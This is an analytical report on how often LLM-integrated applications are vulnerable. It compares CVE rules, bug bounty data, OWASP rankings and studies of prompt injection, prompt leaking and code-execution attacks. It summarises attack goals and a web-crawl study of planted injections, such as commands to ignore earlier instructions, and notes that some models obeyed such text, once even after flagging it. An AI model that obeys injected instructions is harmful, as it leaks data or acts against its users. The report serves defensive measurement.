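CVE numbers come from CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations that the CVE Program has authorised to issue them. CNAs include software companies, open-source projects, researchers and bug bounty providers. Each CNA has a defined scope, such as its own products. The current rules, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on 25 August 2026.

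The CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the product's maker, gets the first chance to issue a CVE number. If the flaw is already public and this CNA refuses or fails to reply within 72 hours, a supervising organisation must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If one does, the supervisor tells another CNA to issue the number. MITRE is one of the CNAs of last resort that can issue it.

The CVE rules give a product's maker less power to deny a flaw than to confirm one. Other CNAs should normally agree when the maker says a vulnerability exists, but they can overrule it when it denies a public flaw. A CNA that can't decide after a reasonable effort should issue a CVE number, which anyone who disagrees can dispute.

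Under the 2024 CNA rules, a CNA can't refuse to assign a CVE ID just because a product uses AI. We Speak CVE's *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*, a podcast with members of the CVE Board, describes the rules as technology neutral for this reason. According to minutes of the Board, which oversees the CVE programme, a working group has drafted more specific advice on AI. The group found that most problems arise in applications rather than in the models.

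Several kinds of finding from academic tests would not normally qualify:

- **Deliberate flaws for research or teaching.** TicketOracle, the purpose-built concert site, could not receive a CVE for the flaw its creators added.
- **Malicious code.** CNAs must not treat general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability, so a skill written to steal passwords would not usually get a CVE. If an attacker tampers with a legitimate product, a CNA may issue one.
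- **Ways around imperfect defences.** A new wording that slips past a prompt filter would probably not count unless the filter had a specific fault or was fundamentally ineffective.
- **Software that was never public.** This excludes many companies' internal chatbots.

A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) should usually treat an insecure default setting as a vulnerability, but it may make an exception if the setting is well documented and widely known. It should not normally issue a CVE for a risky setting that an authorised user chose if the setting's effects are well understood.

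The CVE Program's guidance for researchers who use AI to assess flaws also advises against a CVE if an attack requires an installation that is unsupported or has little relevance to real-world security. This could exclude some taint paths in programs that people normally run only on their own computers.

### Hosted services

Many commercial chatbots run only on the company's servers. The rules allow CVEs for these products, but if every product listed in a record exists only as a hosted service, the CNA must tag the record to show this.

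A company can often fix a hosted service without creating a public record. The CNA rules recommend disclosing a flaw and assigning it a CVE ID if it could cause significant harm, or if people outside the company need to act or assess their risk. But customers of a hosted chatbot usually have nothing to update. The rules also forbid a CNA from assigning an ID to a flaw that nobody has disclosed or expects to disclose.

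OpenAI (2025) issues CVEs for security flaws in its own products and services, including hosted ones. Its policy covers flaws that outsiders report, but not those the company finds through its normal internal processes. The number of CVEs for an OpenAI service therefore depends partly on who found the flaws.

### One flaw or many?

The CVE Program generally counts flaws separately if developers can fix them independently. If a CVE Numbering Authority isn't sure whether they can, it should assign only one CVE ID. It should also treat conditions that depend on each other as a single vulnerability. So a prompt injection that works only because a tool runs the model's output would normally get one CVE ID, although the record can list a CWE for each weakness.

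Products that share vulnerable code share a CVE, but similar mistakes in separate code should get separate CVEs. For example, the eight website plugins that accepted forged conversations could receive eight CVEs if they shared no code, regardless of how many websites ran them.

An incomplete fix can increase the number of CVEs. If someone bypasses the fix, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) may assign a new CVE ID or keep the old one. PALChain received three CVEs as researchers repeatedly bypassed its filters.

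Text-to-SQL is harder to classify because it is unclear whether the fault is in the library or in how people use it. When one product is vulnerable because it uses another's functionality, the number of CVEs under the rules depends on whether that functionality can be used securely. If it can, each known product that uses it insecurely must get its own CVE; otherwise, one CVE must cover them all.

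Of the 100 imaginary chatbots built on LlamaIndex, 90 have a database account that can delete tables. If a read-only account makes the module secure, as its developer's argument implies, the fault lies in each unsafe chatbot. The 90 could then need up to 90 CVEs, provided they are public products and someone finds and discloses each flaw. If the fault is in the code they share, they need only one. MITRE's single CVE for the library, which predates the current rules, places the fault in the shared code.

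## What bug bounties and recorded attacks show

A company can pay for a report about its hosted chatbot without issuing a CVE, so bug bounties cover many commercial products that are missing from public records. But bounty platforms often publish growth rates without totals, and each company decides which flaws it will pay for.

### Reports to HackerOne and huntr

HackerOne runs bug bounty programmes for other organisations. In the summary of its latest annual research report, HackerOne (2026) says that valid reports of AI vulnerabilities rose 222% over two years. A valid report is one found to describe a real flaw. The previous edition gave one-year figures, which HackerOne's *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* repeats. The table shows what each figure counts.

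| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| AI reports up 222% in two years | Valid reports |
| System prompt leakage up 557%, misinformation up 455% and improper output handling up 264% in two years | Valid reports |
| AI reports up 210% in one year (2025 edition) | Valid reports |
| Prompt injection up 540% in one year (2025 edition) | Valid reports |
| 1,121 programmes, up 270% in one year (2025 edition) | Programmes with AI in scope or at least one valid AI report |
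| 92,194 reports, July 2025 to June 2026 | Valid reports of every kind, most of which need not involve AI |
| $89.1 million, July 2025 to June 2026 | Payments for flaws of every kind |

None of these is a susceptibility rate. Calculating one would require the number of applications tested, including those where attacks failed, but researchers usually have nothing to report when an attack on a chatbot fails.

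The growth in programmes could account for the whole rise in AI reports in the 2025 edition. The number of programmes grew to 3.7 times its earlier level and the number of valid AI reports to 3.1 times, so valid AI reports per programme fell by about 16%.

Growth may also have slowed sharply since then. If valid AI reports rose to 3.1 times their starting level after one year and 3.22 times that level after two, they rose only about 4% in the second year. This assumes both editions defined an AI report the same way and covered matching periods, which is uncertain.

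Report counts also depend on how many people are looking for flaws. In McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, Sprague says that reports of all kinds to the company rose 76% in a year, while the share that proved valid held steady. She also says that AI models now help unsophisticated attackers find critical flaws. Making flaws easier to find would increase the number of valid reports even if the software were no worse than before.

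The percentages for particular types of flaw are the hardest to interpret because the summary gives no counts. An increase of 557%, for example, could be a rise from seven reports to 46. Readers also can't work out what share of all reports each type makes up.

The bug bounty platform Huntr specialises in open-source AI software. For *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories*, Ayala and Garcia (2025) gathered 6,427 bug bounty reports on open-source software. They compared AI projects with other software, so the total probably includes many flaws unrelated to AI. It is a count of reports the researchers could collect, not of payments or affected applications.

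The number of reports submitted through huntr would be a poor measure of how many flaws exist. The Apache Software Foundation, which maintains many widely used open-source programs, used to review huntr reports as a courtesy. According to its *huntr.com discontinued*, it stopped because the number of reports had risen sharply while their quality collapsed. Most of the security reports Apache now receives involve some help from a language model, but it found the huntr reports especially careless.

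Individual huntr reports are more informative. Nastaj (2024), in *New, old and new-old web vulnerabilities in the Era of LLMs*, picked out several that he found interesting:

- In LoLLMs, a chat application, a document could contain hidden browser code. If a user uploaded the document and asked about it, the code could run in the user's browser and take control of the server.
- AnythingLLM let users add a web page to a conversation by submitting its address, but it also accepted addresses of private files on the server.
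- ChuanhuChatGPT gave anyone who requested its configuration file the owner's secret keys for OpenAI and other services.

Only the LoLLMs attack depended on the model's reply. Exploiting the ChuanhuChatGPT flaw required no conversation. AgentFuzz found no new flaws in that application, but it was not designed to look for exposed files. Nastaj chose striking cases, so these cases do not show how common each type is.

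### What vendors pay for

OpenAI's security bounty rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. That is fewer than 12 a month across all the company's products, including ordinary web flaws. In March 2026 OpenAI added a second programme for harmful behaviour that doesn't meet its definition of a security vulnerability.

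The table compares how OpenAI, Google and Microsoft treat four findings common in academic tests. The rules date from 2024 to 2026, and companies revise them often.

| Finding | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt leaking | Possibly, if it exposes OpenAI's proprietary information | Only if the prompt contains sensitive information | Excluded |
| Off-task output | Excluded unless it causes demonstrable harm | Excluded in the attacker's own session | Content-related issues excluded |
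| Indirect prompt injection that exposes data | Accepted if it works at least half the time | Accepted, up to $15,000 | Probably accepted, up to $8,000 |
| Code execution inside a sandbox | Excluded | – | Excluded if the model only pretends to run the code |

OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of third-party prompt injections that hijack a victim's agent and make it leak sensitive information or take a harmful action. The company excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information that anyone could find with a search engine. It sometimes runs private programmes for more dangerous jailbreaks, such as ones involving biological risks.

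Running code inside ChatGPT's sandbox doesn't qualify for OpenAI's bug bounty because the product is meant to do that. *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty* (Willison, 2024) quotes a rule that anyone who claims to have escaped the sandbox must include details of the machine on which the code ran. AutoGPT is also supposed to run code, but in one of Nastaj's examples an attacker could make it run a command outside the restricted area.

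In March 2025, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded false or prohibited content that users generate in their own sessions, and accepted a leaked prompt only when it contained sensitive information. Google launched a separate programme for AI products in October 2025. The programme's examples include an injection that sends a summary of a victim's email to the attacker and another that makes Google Home unlock a door, according to OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*. SecurityWeek reports top awards of $15,000 for stealing sensitive data and $20,000 for changing a victim's account or data.

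In December 2025 Microsoft excluded attempts to leak any part of a system prompt from its bounty for Copilot, its AI assistant. It also excluded cases in which the model only appears to run code. LLMSmith tests applications with a hash calculation because of the same problem. By May 2026 Microsoft was offering up to $8,000 for "inference manipulation", the award category that seems closest to prompt injection.

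#### Would HouYi's findings qualify?

Liu and colleagues counted an application as vulnerable to HouYi if any of five attack goals succeeded once. Under these three companies' rules, none of the goals as tested would clearly earn a bounty. The comparison is only an analogy, because each company pays for flaws in its own products and Liu and colleagues attacked other vendors' applications.

| HouYi's goal | Would it qualify? |
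|---|---|
| Reveal the hidden prompt | Only if the prompt contained something sensitive, and not at Microsoft |
| Write an unrelated program | No |
| Add a set word to a reply | No |
| Write a spam email | Probably not, because the attacker only receives text |
| Persuade users to give their age | Not as tested, because the only user was the attacker |

The first goal would rarely qualify even under Google's rule, because Yang and colleagues found access secrets in only 1.6% of leaked prompts. Google might also consider other information sensitive.

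The last goal could become a serious attack if text on a web page made someone else's assistant ask for personal information and send it to the attacker. This would resemble the data theft that OpenAI and Google pay people to report.

The email attack by Wu, Nan and colleagues comes much closer to what these companies want, because it could steal private messages. Its success rate of 73.5% is well above OpenAI's 50% threshold, which the older attacks, at 8.1% or less, would not meet.

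An attacker doesn't need to meet that threshold. If each email has an 8.1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, ten emails give a 57% chance of at least one success. The threshold makes reports easier for OpenAI to reproduce, but a flaw below it can still be dangerous.

### How OWASP ranked the risks

OWASP's list of the top ten risks for LLM applications used to depend entirely on practitioners' judgement. For the August 2026 edition, the project also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI-related harms, according to ReversingLabs. Automatic classifiers sorted the 6,639 records that contained enough detail.

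The practitioners' vote received three quarters of the weight and the incident data one quarter. The organisers chose this split so that one unusual year of data couldn't override the judgement of hundreds of specialists, but a large disagreement between the data and the vote could still move a risk up or down. The table uses the rankings in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank |
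|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (previously system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |

OWASP presumably combined scores instead of ranks, because a weighted average of the vote and incident ranks would not have kept prompt injection in first place. Prompt injection fell outside the top ten on incidents alone, so its average rank would be at least 3.5, while sensitive information disclosure, on which the vote and the data agreed, would average about 2. To stay first on combined scores, prompt injection must have had a large lead in the vote.

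Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident data. Yet Shifat and colleagues found no cases of it in the security advisories they studied. Much of this difference is probably due to where the records came from. A chatbot that gives someone false information can cause harm without an attacker or a software flaw, so it belongs in a database of AI harm but rarely in a security advisory.

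Some of OWASP's records may also describe flaws that nobody exploited, so prompt injection's low rank in the data doesn't measure how often attackers use it.

OWASP attributes the low count to companies putting a lot of effort into defence. Invicti goes further and treats the count as a sign that the defences are working. This is hard to reconcile with the live tests, especially the one in which all 63 email applications were vulnerable. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them.

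The data and the vote matched more closely on excessive agency, which rose to third place. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted by OWASP (2026), says companies should therefore start by limiting what an agent can access once someone has manipulated it.

Improper output handling fell the furthest in OWASP's ranking, although OWASP widened the category to include output shown in command-line terminals. It ranks lower because concern about the other risks grew, and the drop doesn't mean that developers have solved the problem.

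### Instructions planted on web pages

Attackers may also be making little use of prompt injection so far. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched for attempts on the public web, using about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl. That portion covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

The researchers compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, and found 27,860 matches. Many matches came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection, so the researchers grouped similar ones and read examples in context. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

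That is about eight pages per million, or one host in 87,000. It is a lower bound because the search could miss unusual wording, other languages and text inside images. A website can also show an injection only to AI agents and not to Common Crawl's crawler.

Khodayari and colleagues found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. These cases can't be used to estimate prevalence because the researchers searched specifically for suspicious phrases, but they did include them in their analysis of what the injections were for.

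| Aim | Typical instruction | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system | Produce random numbers | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect content or personal data | Do not copy this page or train on it | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI visitors | Include a set word in a form | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | Abandon the current task | 2,632 | 121 |
| Improve a reputation | Give only a positive review | 1,521 | 139 |
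| Steal data | Reveal hidden instructions or secrets | 13 | 10 |

The numbers add up to more than the total of 15,387 because some injections had several aims.

Website owners probably wrote most of these injections to deter or confuse scrapers, the software that copies their pages. In the Common Crawl data, site operators had added 81% of the injections. Another 18% were in material that other organisations had posted, such as job advertisements, and 2% were in comments and other contributions from users. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but an owner who tells a scraper to produce nonsense may see it as self-defence.

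Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and one template appeared on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts. Counting each host as a separate attacker would therefore exaggerate the number of people involved. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that time.

About 70% of these instructions were in places that browsers don't display, such as the HTTP headers a server sends with a page. Site owners often hid the rest by making the text tiny or the same colour as the background.

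#### Did the injections work?

An injection on a page is an attempted attack, and whether it succeeds depends on the application that reads the page. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 different injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The researchers read every reply and counted a success if the model followed the injection instead of summarising the page.

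Only 81 trials succeeded, or 1.6%.

| Format given to the model | Injections followed | Trials that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Complete server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Converting a page to plain text removes the clues that an instruction was hidden, so the instruction looks like ordinary content. Small models were the most susceptible, following 8% of the injections in plain text. The rates for the two longest formats are low partly because some pages were too long for the models to process.

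The closed commercial models pointed out the injection in 25% of trials, more often than the other groups. But in six trials across all the models, a model identified the malicious instruction and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

The trials show that some real injections can change a model's answer, but not that any had harmed a user or compromised a working application. The models had no tools and performed only one task. The researchers didn't adapt injections that failed, whereas the HouYi and email attacks were reworded until they worked, so the 1.6% is no guide to how well an application would resist a determined attacker.

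Google also searched Common Crawl for known patterns, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false alarms. It found pranks, attempts to deter AI agents, search engine optimisation and some malicious attacks, according to SecurityWeek. A small number tried to make an AI system send private data. Google saw few advanced attacks like those researchers had published in 2025, and inferred that attackers were not yet using them on a large scale, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*.

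Khodayari and colleagues report that Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. The increase is in attempts, and it doesn't show whether applications became more or less resistant over the same period.

An assistant that summarised a million randomly chosen pages would encounter about eight with injections. If it followed 1.6% of those injections, it would follow one for roughly every eight million pages it read, and most of the ones it followed would be requests for something like random numbers. This estimate is rough because real assistants don't choose pages at random, and injections were less common on the most popular sites.

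The average is also a poor measure of the risk to a particular target. Someone who wants a company's private messages can email its staff directly, and Common Crawl would not include that attack because it contains no private email.

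## Why the estimates disagree

The highest rates come from tests that count almost any loss of control over a chatbot, and the lowest comes from a scan of code, most of which doesn't let a model do anything dangerous. The table compares the main studies, and its last column shows how many findings vendors or developers confirmed.

| Study | Sampling frame | Test | What counts as a finding | Rate | Confirmed |
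|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HouYi tests | 36 commercial products, most from an online directory | Prompt injection on live products | Any of five goals worked once | 86% | 10 of 31 applications |
| Yang and colleagues | 200 applications on each of six platforms | Prompt leaking | Consistent leaked text, or the developer's confirmation | 89% | All six platforms acknowledged the reports |
| Yu and colleagues, Wei and Xue, Ogundoyin and colleagues | Custom GPTs | Prompt leaking | The GPT revealed its instructions | 93% to 99% | – |
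| Email tests | 63 applications that manage email | Indirect prompt injection | Stolen or deleted email, phishing or a false message | 100% | 22 of 67 vendors |
| Liu and colleagues (LLMSmith) | 51 applications that seemed likely to run code | Attacks on live applications | The attacker's code or database command ran | 33% | No total; seven reports went unanswered |
| Prompt-to-SQL tests | Five open-source database applications | Attacks on local copies | Changed data or a changed answer | 100% | – |
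| AgentFuzz | 20 popular agents with a web service | Fuzzing | Harmful text reached a sink | 70% | 23 CVEs for 34 flaws |
| Internet scan | 63,243 servers running 21 products | Version matching | The version has a known flaw | 46% | Nobody attempted an attack |
| He and colleagues (TaintP2X) | 4,772 repositories with a model connection and a sink | Static analysis | A taint path from the model's reply to a sink | 1.6% | 7 of 40 submitted issues |

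The figures from vulnerability records don't belong in this table because they are shares of recorded flaws, not of applications. For example, Shifat and colleagues found prompt injection in 18% of advisories.

A single choice within one study can change its estimate just as much. Adaptive attacks raised HouYi's rate on the same ten products from 30% to 80%, and counting only leaked prompts would lower its overall rate to 36%.

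Vendor confirmations are also hard to compare. A vendor can acknowledge a report without agreeing that the flaw is serious, and a finding may be correct even if the vendor never replies.

### The choice of denominator

LLMSmith's results can produce four very different rates, depending on which applications go in the denominator.

| Calculation | Rate | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 80% | Of the applications that could run code, the share that let an attacker run code on the server |
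| 14 of 24 | 58% | Of the live applications with public source code and a function known to be dangerous, the share the researchers exploited |
| 17 of 51 | 33% | Of all the applications tested, the share the researchers exploited |
| 14 of 453 | 3% | Of the repositories first found on GitHub, the share known to have led to an exploitable application |

The first row counts only remote code execution, while the others include the one successful SQL injection.

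The 80% figure is the most useful one for a developer who plans to let a model run code on a server. The 33% figure depends partly on how many irrelevant applications the sample includes. Adding ten chatbots that can't run code would lower it to 28% without making any application safer.

The 3% is a minimum, because Liu and colleagues did not test 429 of the 453 repositories. If their attacks worked on all 429, the rate would be 98%. The true rate is probably much closer to 3%, since many repositories contain code that nobody has deployed, but the tests can't show how close.

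The denominator also affects the comparison between applications with and without public source code. The researchers exploited 58% of the applications with public code and 11% of those without. Leaving out applications that malfunctioned or couldn't run code changes these rates to 14 of 16 (88%) and 3 of 12 (25%). The ratio between the rates falls from about five to three and a half, so the way the researchers chose applications explains part of the gap. Access to the code may explain some of the rest, although the researchers later found public repositories for eight of the applications they had collected as closed-source.

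Comparisons between tools have the same problem. AgentFuzz found 20% of the 35 known flaws that He and colleagues collected, but 58% of the 12 it could test. The lower figure matters to someone choosing a tool to scan any kind of project, and the higher one to someone who already has a running agent to test.

### What a margin of error covers

Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty even when researchers choose them well. A standard way to express this is the 95% Wilson interval, which gives a range of plausible true rates:

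(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of applications and *z* is 1.96. For HouYi's 31 of 36 applications, the interval is about 71% to 94%.

The Wilson interval works better for small samples than the simpler margin of error in many textbooks. In the prompt-to-SQL tests, all five applications were vulnerable. The simpler formula gives a margin of zero, though five applications are too few to justify that certainty. The Wilson interval runs from 57% to 100%.

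Neither formula corrects for a biased sampling frame. Suppose that half of all LLM-integrated applications are internal company tools, which never appear in a public directory, and that only 40% of these are vulnerable, compared with 86% of public products. The overall rate would then be 63%, well outside the interval for HouYi. Testing 3,600 products from the directory instead of 36 would narrow the interval to between 85% and 87%, which would still exclude the overall rate.

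The interval also doesn't account for disagreement over what counts as success. A reader who considers writing an off-topic program harmless can't use the 71% as a cautious estimate of the share of dangerous applications.

### Correcting the lowest estimate

TaintP2X reported taint paths in 75 of 4,772 repositories, or 1.6%. Some of those reports were false alarms, and the tool also missed real flaws. A rough correction multiplies the number of reports by the tool's precision and divides by its recall:

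75 × 0.68 / 0.77 = 66 repositories, or 1.4%

It is unclear whether the count of 75 projects already excludes false alarms. If it does, the estimate needs correcting only for missed flaws and rises to 97 repositories, or 2.0%. Recall is also uncertain because He and colleagues measured it on just 35 known flaws. Allowing for both uncertainties gives a range of about 1.2% to 2.6%.

TaintP2X may miss more flaws in unfamiliar projects than it did in that test, but it would have to miss more than 98% of the vulnerable repositories for its rate to reach the 70% that AgentFuzz found. The two rates much more likely differ because of what the researchers scanned.

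A narrower denominator also gives a higher rate here. Before removing false alarms, TaintP2X had 263 candidates in which a model's reply seemed to reach a sink, and 95 of these (36%) were real. Taint paths are therefore rare among repositories that use a model, but fairly common where the software acts on the model's output.

### How a common flaw can be rare in the records

Prompt injection can affect most applications and still make up a small share of recorded vulnerabilities. Let *N* be the number of flaws of one type, and *r* the chance that someone finds such a flaw and reports it, and that a database accepts and records it. That type's share of all records is:

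*N* × *r* / (the sum of *N* × *r* over all types)

Suppose 1,000 applications contain 860 prompt injection flaws and 100 ordinary server flaws, such as missing login checks. Prompt injection makes up 90% of the flaws. If databases record 1% of the injection flaws and 30% of the server flaws, they will contain about 9 injection records and 30 server records. Prompt injection then makes up only 22% of the records.

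The table shows how this share changes with the recording rate for prompt injection, while the rate for server flaws stays at 30%.

| Injection flaws recorded | Expected injection records | Share of all records |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 3% |
| 1% | 8.6 | 22% |
| 5% | 43 | 59% |
| 30% | 258 | 90% |

The records alone aren't enough to work out how common prompt injection flaws are. The 18% that Shifat and colleagues found is consistent with all flaws being equally likely to be recorded and other flaws outnumbering prompt injection by more than four to one. It is also consistent with injection flaws being 8.6 times as common as the rest but 39 times less likely to be recorded. Choosing between these explanations requires separate evidence about *r*.

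#### What is known about recording rates

Several studies give partial evidence by showing how many CVEs followed from the flaws researchers found. AgentFuzz's 34 flaws led to 23 CVEs, and AgentDoS's 36 led to 15. The attacks on 63 email applications have led to 16.

The share of vulnerabilities reported by LLMSmith that have a CVE depends on how they are counted. Dividing its 13 CVEs by its 20 vulnerabilities gives 65%, but 17 of the 20 (85%) have a CVE after allowing for shared CVEs and one earlier report.

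These rates are far above the 1% in the invented example. They cover only the last steps, though, because in each case a research team had already found the flaw and had good reason to seek a CVE. Most of the flaws could also let an attacker damage a server or steal data. None of the studies shows how many similar flaws remain undiscovered.

Prompt leaking probably has a much lower recording rate. In Yang and colleagues' study, only 1.6% of the leaks found exposed access secrets, such as keys for other online services. If databases accepted only those cases, *r* could not exceed 1.6% even if someone found and reported every leak. Databases sometimes accept other leaks, so the 1.6% limit is an illustration, not an estimate.

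Recording rates also change over time. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of how language models are changing vulnerability research, the number of CVE records more than doubled in 2026, with increases for every type of flaw. Among flaws of known age, reports of severe ones at least a decade old rose to between 6 and 11 times the 2025 rate. Those flaws were already in the software, so the rise reflects more effective searching.

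*SoK* finds the timing of the increase consistent with the arrival of AI tools that look for vulnerabilities. Few records name the tool used to find a vulnerability, so nobody knows how much of the increase is due to AI.

AI tools may be better at finding a missing login check in source code than a prompt injection in a hosted chatbot, so they may change each type's share of records by raising some recording rates more than others. Suppose the recording rate for server flaws in the invented example had risen from 15% to 30% while the rate for prompt injection stayed at 1%. Prompt injection's share of records would have fallen from 36% to 22%, even though the applications were no safer.

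### Testing the other explanations

Low recording rates can explain the disagreement, but not why databases would miss one type of flaw more than another. Direct evidence shows that one CVE can cover many applications, that labels hide the model's role, and that researchers choose targets they expect to be vulnerable. The evidence on hosted services is partial, and there is almost none on publication bias.

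#### One CVE for many applications

The clearest evidence comes from LLMSmith, in which six CVEs cover the vulnerable functions that led Liu and colleagues to 453 repositories, about 75 per CVE. All 13 of the project's CVEs are for frameworks, and the paper lists none for the 17 applications the researchers exploited.

This explains why there are far fewer records than vulnerable applications. It may not change the mix of vulnerability types, because ordinary flaws also spread through shared libraries. Prompt injection would be underrepresented only if its CVEs covered more applications, on average, than CVEs for other flaws. That is plausible for code execution and text-to-SQL, where many developers rely on the same few frameworks, but no study has made the comparison.

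#### Missing hosted services

The main studies of vulnerability records and the main prompt injection tests covered almost entirely different software. Shifat and colleagues studied advisories for open-source packages, Shen and colleagues studied 50 projects on GitHub, and *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* covers 230 open-source components. The HouYi tests, the custom GPT studies and the study by Yang and colleagues attacked hosted products. A flaw in one of those products would not have appeared in any of the three collections of records.

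This difference in coverage is enough to explain much of the disagreement between those studies. It does not show how many hosted products are missing from the CVE list as a whole. Researchers could count the records tagged as hosted services, but they would still miss flaws that vendors fixed without telling anyone.

#### Labels that hide the model's role

The evidence for this explanation is strong. Five researchers on the LLM-in-the-loop study read each record and reconstructed the attack, because they couldn't reliably tell from existing records whether a model was involved. About two thirds of the 41 flaws that needed a model had one of four ordinary injection labels, such as code injection or SQL injection.

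Dataset labels can also make flaws involving models look more common than they are. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* reports that an earlier dataset of 1,229 vulnerabilities in LLM software contained only 11 in which the model was a necessary part of the attack. The others were ordinary flaws in software connected with language models. For example, a flaw in Transformers, a widely used library for running models, let an attacker run code by getting someone to load a malicious model file, but the attack worked before the model had produced any text.

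Hidden labels therefore can't explain most of the gap. Researchers who read the records themselves found more cases than a search for the prompt injection CWE would have returned, but still found that a minority of recorded flaws involved a model, from 1.4% in the LLM-in-the-loop study to 37% in the agents that Shen and colleagues examined.

Much of that range comes from the denominator. LLM-in-the-loop classified 2,772 of its 2,888 records as unrelated to language models. Of the other 116, 41 (35%) needed a model, close to the 37% for agents. The match may be a coincidence, because the definitions differ and its researchers probably left out flaws they couldn't reproduce.

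#### Researchers choosing likely targets

Several studies deliberately chose applications that were likely to have flaws. LLMSmith, for example, collected closed-source applications using keywords such as "data analysis" and "csv". AgentFuzz and the email study were similarly selective.

This is a sensible way to find flaws, and its results are useful for similar applications. But it also means the 33%, 70% and 100% figures can't be generalized to all LLM-integrated applications.

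The HouYi researchers and Yang and colleagues report rates of 86% and 89% for simpler attacks, mainly because both studies counted an attack as a success if the chatbot lost track of its task or revealed its instructions, which almost any chatbot can do. Target selection doesn't explain these high rates. The HouYi researchers chose working, publicly available products without first checking for signs of weakness, and Yang and colleagues selected applications from different categories and levels of popularity on each platform.

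#### Publication bias

Publication bias occurs when striking results are more likely to be published than dull ones. A team that attacked 30 chatbots and broke two might struggle to publish the result, or might improve the attack until it worked more often. Researchers who build a new tool also have an incentive to show that it finds many flaws.

Small studies with modest results are the easiest to abandon, so a common check for publication bias is whether small studies report higher rates than large ones. These studies show no such pattern: the rate is 33% for 51 applications, 89% for 1,200, 1.6% for 4,772 repositories and 98.8% for 10,000 custom GPTs. But we can conclude very little from this, because the studies measure different things.

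Researchers do publish some unimpressive results. TaintP2X reports a low rate, and the HouYi paper includes the simple attacks that mostly failed. These examples don't show that researchers usually publish low figures. Testing for publication bias properly would require a list of studies registered before anyone knew the results.

### The case that academic rates overstate the risk

Many attacks that succeed in academic tests would do little harm. The table shows how often the leaked prompts that Yang and colleagues analysed contained something more sensitive than the application's basic instructions.

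| Information in the leaked prompt | Share of leaks |
|---|---|
| Details of tools and workflows | 5.1% |
| Private documents or other stored knowledge | 4.7% |
| The developer's personal details | 2.9% |
| Access secrets | 1.6% |
| The platform's internal security rules | 0.8% |

These shares add up to 15.1%, so at least about 85% of the leaks exposed only the application's basic instructions. Counting only the more sensitive leaks would lower the rate across the 1,200 applications from 89% to at most 13%, and counting only access secrets would lower it to 1.4%.

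Vendors' responses partly support this view, since only two of the six platforms gave the leaks a severity rating. Yang and colleagues quote OpenAI's policy that model safety problems are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". That policy partly concerns what suits a bounty programme, so it doesn't show that OpenAI considers the leaks harmless.

Findings from source code can overstate the risk in a different way, because some taint paths are in demonstration code or in programs that people run only on their own computers.

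Academic testers can also spend hours on one application and rewrite attacks that fail, which are advantages many attackers lack. But a determined criminal can do the same, so this is a reason to doubt that attacks are frequent, not that they are possible.

The HouYi and LLMSmith results are also old, and several newer models resist the simple wording that worked then.

### The case that records understate the risk

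A flaw has to pass several stages before it appears in a database, and there is evidence that most stages exclude some flaws. Developers ignored or disputed 52 of the 221 flaws that Shen and colleagues collected, and fixed some others without announcing it. Even flaws that researchers have demonstrated can be missing from databases, as with the 13 AgentDoS projects that have no CVEs.

The estimates differ most clearly on prompt leaking. Yang and colleagues found it in 1,064 applications, while Shifat and colleagues found it in none of their 100 advisories.

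A leaked prompt can help an attacker carry out a more serious attack. Yang and colleagues cite a flaw in Windsurf, an AI code editor, that let an attacker use information from the hidden prompt to exploit a poorly protected tool and steal configuration files. They also describe CVE-2024-5184, in which crafted prompts made an email assistant reveal its instructions and bypass its controls, exposing data. It could be reasonable to leave harmless leaks out of a database, but whoever decides which leaks to record may not know what other weaknesses the application has.

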